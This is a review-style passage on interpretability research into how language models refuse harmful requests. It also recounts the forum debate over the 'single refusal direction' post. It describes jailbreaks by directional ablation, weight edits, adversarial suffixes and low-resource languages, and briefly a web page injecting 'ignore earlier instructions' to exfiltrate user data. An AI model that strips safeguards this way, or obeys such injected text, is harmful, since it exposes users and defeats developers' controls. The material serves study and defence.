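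The most informative cases were harmful instructions that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for these cases grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the template tokens after the instruction, so on this account those directions mainly captured refusal rather than harmfulness.

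The grouping alone doesn't rule out that the model misjudges harm by the end of the prompt and responds accordingly. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a prompt could cause harm. For harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This comparison is not decisive, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word associated with refusing.

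Harmful prompts provide a better test because the correct answer is then "Certainly", which a direction representing harm should reinforce. Adding the refusal direction instead changed the answer to "No", which is strong evidence that the direction does not simply represent harm. However, this does not show that the direction represents a decision to decline, since a model that says "No" here has answered the question.

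*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a similar gap between sounding like a refusal and refusing. It tested Qwen3 1.7B, with reasoning mode switched off, on questions that models could not answer correctly. Three candidate refusal directions lay 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing the model's activations along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals. Only about a third of these replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced the same proportion of refusals. In this model, the directions seem to control how the reply opens more than whether the model refuses. Gemma 2 2B completed up to 87% of its refusals under a very strong push, so the gap varies with the model and the strength of the intervention.

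*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a detector that identifies harmful prompts using a model's own harmfulness signal, which is separate from refusal. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it identified 75% of harmful prompts to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this task. The harmfulness signal also largely survived fine-tuning intended to make models accept harmful instructions.

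### Whether fine-tuning creates the direction

Fine-tuning does not appear to create the refusal direction, since some base models already have it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refused 48% of harmful instructions given in a chat-like format, while chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless instructions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled refusal before and after chat fine-tuning, and a vector computed from the chat model could cause or prevent refusals in the base model.

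Base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their training data. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about what Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained on, so they also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates ChatGPT. It refused too, but their evidence from that model went against the idea that fine-tuning only reinforces an existing mechanism. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, they add that Pythia 12B, another model with older data, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. A model can therefore learn some refusal from ordinary text, although much depends on whether the prompt describes it as an assistant.

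*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report, tracked directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B using 39 saved versions of the model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on refusal in the finished chat model, so pretraining supplied part of this model's direction. Directions from any stage after pretraining had a much larger effect.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

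Yu and colleagues at Meta used the direction to design a defence called ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. The procedure recomputes the direction every four training steps as the weights change. ReFAT also trains the model to answer harmless requests, and the model runs without ablation after training.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without ablation.

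| Model and attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, ablation | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, adversarial suffix | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ablation | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial suffix | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 7B, ablation | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 7B, adversarial suffix | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 |

ReFAT changed MMLU scores by less than one point. On Llama-3 8B, two other methods that train against simulated attacks did slightly better than ReFAT against suffix attacks, which succeeded 11.8% and 9.1% of the time. But these methods left the model vulnerable to ablation, which succeeded 36.5% and 45.0% of the time, and they required several times more computation than ReFAT.

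These results show that training can make refusal survive the removal of one direction, so a model need not depend heavily on it. However, the ablation attack in Yu and colleagues' tests removed only the difference-of-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues later found other directions that control refusal, and the tests do not show how well ReFAT protects against attacks on those. *HARC* (2026) describes a different defence, which builds on the separation Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal directions. It fine-tunes the model to link the two, so that recognising harm is more likely to lead to refusal.

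ReFAT still failed on some suffixes that led Llama to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to having computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, and suggest using more varied ones.

### Refusal in other languages

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examined language more systematically, testing Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. It started from a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that the refusal direction carries over between languages. With straightforward translations, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, and nearly 80% in those with the least. These rates count any reply that was not a refusal, whether or not it was useful.

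For most languages, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations. In languages such as Turkish and Swahili, the information about harm was present, but the activations often did not lie far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the late layers. The models seem to lose the information about harm in these languages, so a stronger link between harm and refusal would not be enough.

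## How Forum commenters received the post, and how its authors later judged it

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* appeared on 27 April 2024, and readers soon raised several questions that later papers would test. One asked whether the few per cent of refusals that survived ablation depended on another dimension. Another asked whether base models already had the direction. One author replied that preliminary evidence suggested base models learn a feature for harm, which safety fine-tuning then uses. Someone else suggested training models against an adversary that searches for harmful steering vectors, an idea close to the defence that Yu and colleagues later built. Another reader found harmless entries in AdvBench, one of the collections of harmful instructions, including advice to be careful on public Wi-Fi. A few such entries would have little effect on an average over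 128 instructions.

The longer arguments were about how much of the work was new, whether refusal mattered, what the result proved and whether the team should have published it.

### Credit for earlier work

The post had not cited *Representation Engineering*. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of that paper, posted a comment on behalf of its lead author, Andy Zou. Zou wrote that section 6.2 "shows exactly this", and that a demonstration notebook published with the paper's code jailbroke a model by adding a "harmlessness" direction.

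Arditi apologised and took responsibility for leaving out a related-work section, but denied that the work was a duplicate. He argued that Section 6.2 shows how to detect harmfulness and strengthen refusal in one model, Vicuna-13B, whereas his team's main result was a way to remove refusal consistently while keeping the output coherent. He agreed that making a model refuse by adding a direction was not new. His team had not known about the notebook, which applied the intervention to a single prompt on a single model.

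Zou answered that removing refusal only required putting a minus sign in front of the direction, and that an experiment that either induces or removes refusal shows that a single direction can mediate it. He regarded ablation as an unnecessary special case of adding a multiple of the direction. Ablation does add a multiple of the direction, but the multiple changes with each activation.

Nina Panickssery, who had published an early attempt to steer models out of refusing, listed six things she considered new compared with both her work and Zou's. Hendrycks called her account inaccurate and answered most of it point by point.

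| New in the post, according to Panickssery | Hendrycks's answer |
|---|---|
| It removes refusal fully, with much less damage to coherence and other abilities than ordinary steering | The paper and notebook show that the models remain coherent |
| It tests ablation thoroughly as an alternative to trying many steering strengths | His team tried ablation too, but found no substantial benefit for jailbreaking |
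| It finds that contrasting harmful with harmless instructions works best, and compares token positions | His team also used harmful and harmless instructions |
| It finds that removing one direction at all layers works better than steering at one layer | His team also intervened at several layers |
| It covers many models | The paper used Vicuna and the notebook Llama 2, and the general approach worked on many models |
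| It turns the intervention into a change to the weights | The paper also edits weights |

Panickssery accepted that the earlier paper had explored many of these things somewhere, but asked whether it had done so specifically for removing refusal. In her experience, it was easy to reduce or increase refusals, but hard to remove them completely without the right vector and technique. On the last row of the table, she replied that she had looked through the paper again and found no weight edit of the same type. Its method fine-tunes a model to change its representations, whereas weight orthogonalization needs no optimisation.

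She said that she was not in the research group, but she had supervised Arditi and Obeso's earlier project and commented on the post before publication, and the NeurIPS paper lists her as a co-author. She was therefore not a neutral judge, but anyone can check her point about weight edits against the two texts.

As Zou had said, subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation in the later comparison, but it usually did more damage, as Arditi's emphasis on coherence would suggest. Arditi's statement that *Representation Engineering* did not report bypassing refusal was too broad, because an experiment in that paper had bypassed refusal with a happiness direction. The two works still differ, because the earlier paper did not systematically test removing a refusal direction across many models.

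The argument about conduct was more bitter. Arditi had written that his team examined section 6.2 carefully before writing the post. Zou replied that knowingly leaving out what were probably the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he allowed that norms are weaker for a blog post. Arditi explained that his team had read the section to check that their findings were distinct, and had concluded they were. Hendrycks added that he had discussed the earlier work with the project's supervisor months before. Readers quickly voted his comment down to −18, and he accused some of them of retaliating to hide an embarrassing oversight.

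Part of the quarrel arose because Hendrycks edited his first comment after Arditi had replied, adding the final sentence "This should be cited". Later readers therefore saw a request for a citation, followed by a reply that seemed to resist it. One commenter, who had heard about the change from the authors, called the edit bad faith. Arditi explained the order of events in a note dated 30 April, which appears in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, the Forum's page of his contributions. He also wrote there that the request was "highly reasonable" and that his team was at fault for not citing the paper from the start.

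By then the team had changed the post. On 28 April they added a related-work section to separate their contributions from what was already known. On 29 April Arditi reported that they had also removed a section headed "Citing this work", to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. This answered one of Hendrycks's objections. Panickssery had argued that people should be free to post research updates without a full literature review. Hendrycks agreed, provided they did not expect others to cite those updates. Otherwise, he said, researchers would have a reason to post daily notes just to claim priority.

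The new section of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* acknowledges that section 6.2 "overlaps significantly" with the team's experiments on inducing refusal, and says that section reports no results on bypassing refusal. In the introduction to their June paper, Arditi and colleagues cite Zou's work both for extracting directions from contrasting pairs of prompts and for steering. Nanda had meanwhile agreed on X that the earlier paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks said this would resolve the matter if the coverage was fair.

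Another commenter, who knew all the authors, thought they had assigned credit poorly at first but corrected this when pushed. The commenter rejected the charge of plagiarism, arguing that changing an experimental setup and extending it to larger models is original work. Both judgments seem fair.

### Whether refusal was worth studying

One commenter accepted the result but was disappointed that researchers who worry about existential risk were treating refusal as a matter of safety. The commenter argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or is at most misaligned with a company's censorship policy. On this view, robust refusals matter mainly because developers should be able to choose how a model behaves, even against a user's wishes.

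Nanda replied that the project was primarily interpretability research. The team had wanted to test their methods by seeing whether they could use knowledge of a model's internals to accomplish something on a real task. He tentatively thought they had, though less than he would have liked. He also granted part of the criticism. He did not care whether GPT-4 used rude words, and he did not think refusal had much to do with models that deceive their developers, a risk he cared a lot about. But he expected future models to be able to help terrorists make biological weapons. Companies would offer such models through an interface they controlled, and he wanted those models to resist jailbreaks as far as possible.

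That argument applies to models whose weights the company keeps private. Directional ablation needs access to the model's internals, so a user who can only send prompts cannot apply it. For these models, the research matters because it helps people understand and resist jailbreaks. One commenter also doubted that refusals are the right safeguard for such dangerous capabilities, arguing that developers should not train models that can materially help with weapon design and should destroy any that turn out to be able to.

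Other replies questioned the assumption that a model has one user whose wishes it should follow. A model browsing the web might read a page that contains instructions to ignore its earlier instructions and send its user's private data to the page's owner. The user would want the model to decline, which is in effect a refusal. Another commenter argued that an AI with real power must be able to turn down people who lack the authority to give an order, just as a president should not start a nuclear war because someone asks nicely. Refusal can serve the user in these cases, but the April experiments used only direct requests for harmful content, so they don't show that the same direction controls these refusals.

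### Whether the result showed that interpretability works

One sceptic challenged Nanda's claim of success on a real task, accepting that the task was real but seeing no improvement over existing methods, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals. The sceptic therefore did not think the result made it any less likely that the team's techniques were "fake" and its understanding of models wrong.

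The main reply was about how interpretability researchers can fool themselves by finding a pattern inside a model, attaching a persuasive story to it and never discovering that the story is wrong. One commenter described two protections. The first is to collect strong evidence at every level of an explanation, which is very difficult for neural networks. The second is to do something hard and new on a real system, because success is valuable even if the theory behind it is wrong.

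A related argument was that someone who searches a model for anything interpretable will find something, such as a feature for Arabic text, but may learn little about whether the method works where it matters. This is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Arditi's team had picked refusal from the fairly small set of behaviours that many people cared about. The sceptic had not realised that this was the point, and agreed that it made the results slightly better.

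The two sides disagreed more about fine-tuning. The sceptic doubted that anyone who simply wanted to remove refusals would choose this method after carefully comparing all the options. One author suggested that it might suit people with little memory or computing power, because it avoids the computationally demanding backward pass that training needs. The author called this speculative, but considered even a new technique slightly worse than fine-tuning a partial victory for interpretability. In their published abstract, Arditi and colleagues went further and called their weight edit simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, which is a narrower claim than saying that it gives better results.

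An author also asked whether a good score on HarmBench would change the sceptic's mind. The sceptic was inclined to declare the team a winner if its method beat the best existing techniques under the same assumptions. The June paper's mixed HarmBench results did not clearly meet that standard.

Nanda later pointed to different evidence, which was that many people were using the technique on open-weight models. He did not know why they preferred it to fine-tuning, but he took their choice to mean that it beat existing methods "on some metric". Popularity is good evidence that the method is practical, but much weaker evidence for the team's explanation of refusal. The experiments that removed and induced refusal support that explanation better, and the sceptic's comparison with fine-tuning does not weaken their evidence.

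### Whether the team should have published

Before publication, the team had discussed whether to release a new way to jailbreak a model's weights. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* argues that releasing it added no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples could cheaply undo safety training, and base models without safety training were already public for every chat model in the study. The team hoped that another demonstration of how fragile the safeguards were would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage better safety training.

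The point about base models is weaker than the one about fine-tuning. Someone who wanted a helpful chat model without refusals would still have had to turn a base model into one, and Kissane and colleagues later found that base models may refuse too.

Many people did want an altered model. In an early follow-up comment, Nanda counted more than 2,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He later put the number at about 5,000, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads each, in a review for LessWrong, the larger discussion site that also carries Alignment Forum posts. LessWrong members judge each year which older posts have lasted, and they took up the posts from 2024 at the end of 2025. They nominated 671 of that year's 4,826 posts, according to the site's *voting results for the 2024 review*.

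He had originally thought publication was clearly fine, because anyone who cared enough would fine-tune a model, and with open weights one such person could supply everyone else. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote in the review, because there was real demand. He guessed that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

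Nanda still believed that jailbroken open models would have been available without the paper, and that it had made little difference in that respect. It is plausible that some such models would have existed, but less clear that there would have been as many or that they would have been as easy to make, since he explained their spread by saying that the method removed a practical obstacle. The upload and download figures don't show how much harm followed, because they rely on the label people put in a model's name and don't record what anyone did with the models.

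He also wrote that the paper had probably helped people take the weakness of open models' safeguards more seriously, but he did not know whether that had led to any change. Some researchers have since tried to measure and reduce this weakness. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested seven versions of a model trained with different safety measures, along with three existing open-weight models, before and after removing refusal with Arditi et al.'s method. Models whose only safety training was learning to refuse were the most fragile. Combining several measures during pretraining, including filtering the data for safety, rephrasing some of it and adding labels, gave partial protection.

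That result bears on another commenter's worry about the original post. If refusal depends on one direction, a discovery that helps researchers understand a model also helps people who want to misuse it. The only remedy this commenter could think of was to blur the direction during pretraining, which would sacrifice one of the few things researchers understood about the model's internals. Yu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could make refusal depend less on the direction, and the pretraining measures changed the model's training data. Neither approach was meant to make the model harder to interpret, though either one might.

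### Influence on research

In his review, Nanda gave more weight to the paper's effect on other researchers than to the altered models. He said the paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any he had supervised through the MATS program, and had inspired at least some research within all the leading AI companies. For a time, people often named it when he asked what had drawn them into mechanistic interpretability.

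Nanda had not expected this, and attributed it largely to the application. Switching refusal off is interesting, hard to fake and easy to achieve with interpretability methods, so it gave him a short example of how "interpretability is real". The example also suits the direction his work has taken. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems where they can test whether their methods help. He didn't think the refusal paper influenced that change much.

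As the paper became well known, the question of credit came up again in a milder form. Nanda wrote that he often meets people who think the paper introduced steering vectors, and that many readers first learned from it that a concept can correspond to a direction. He acknowledged that the team had "accidentally claimed some credit" for that broader finding.
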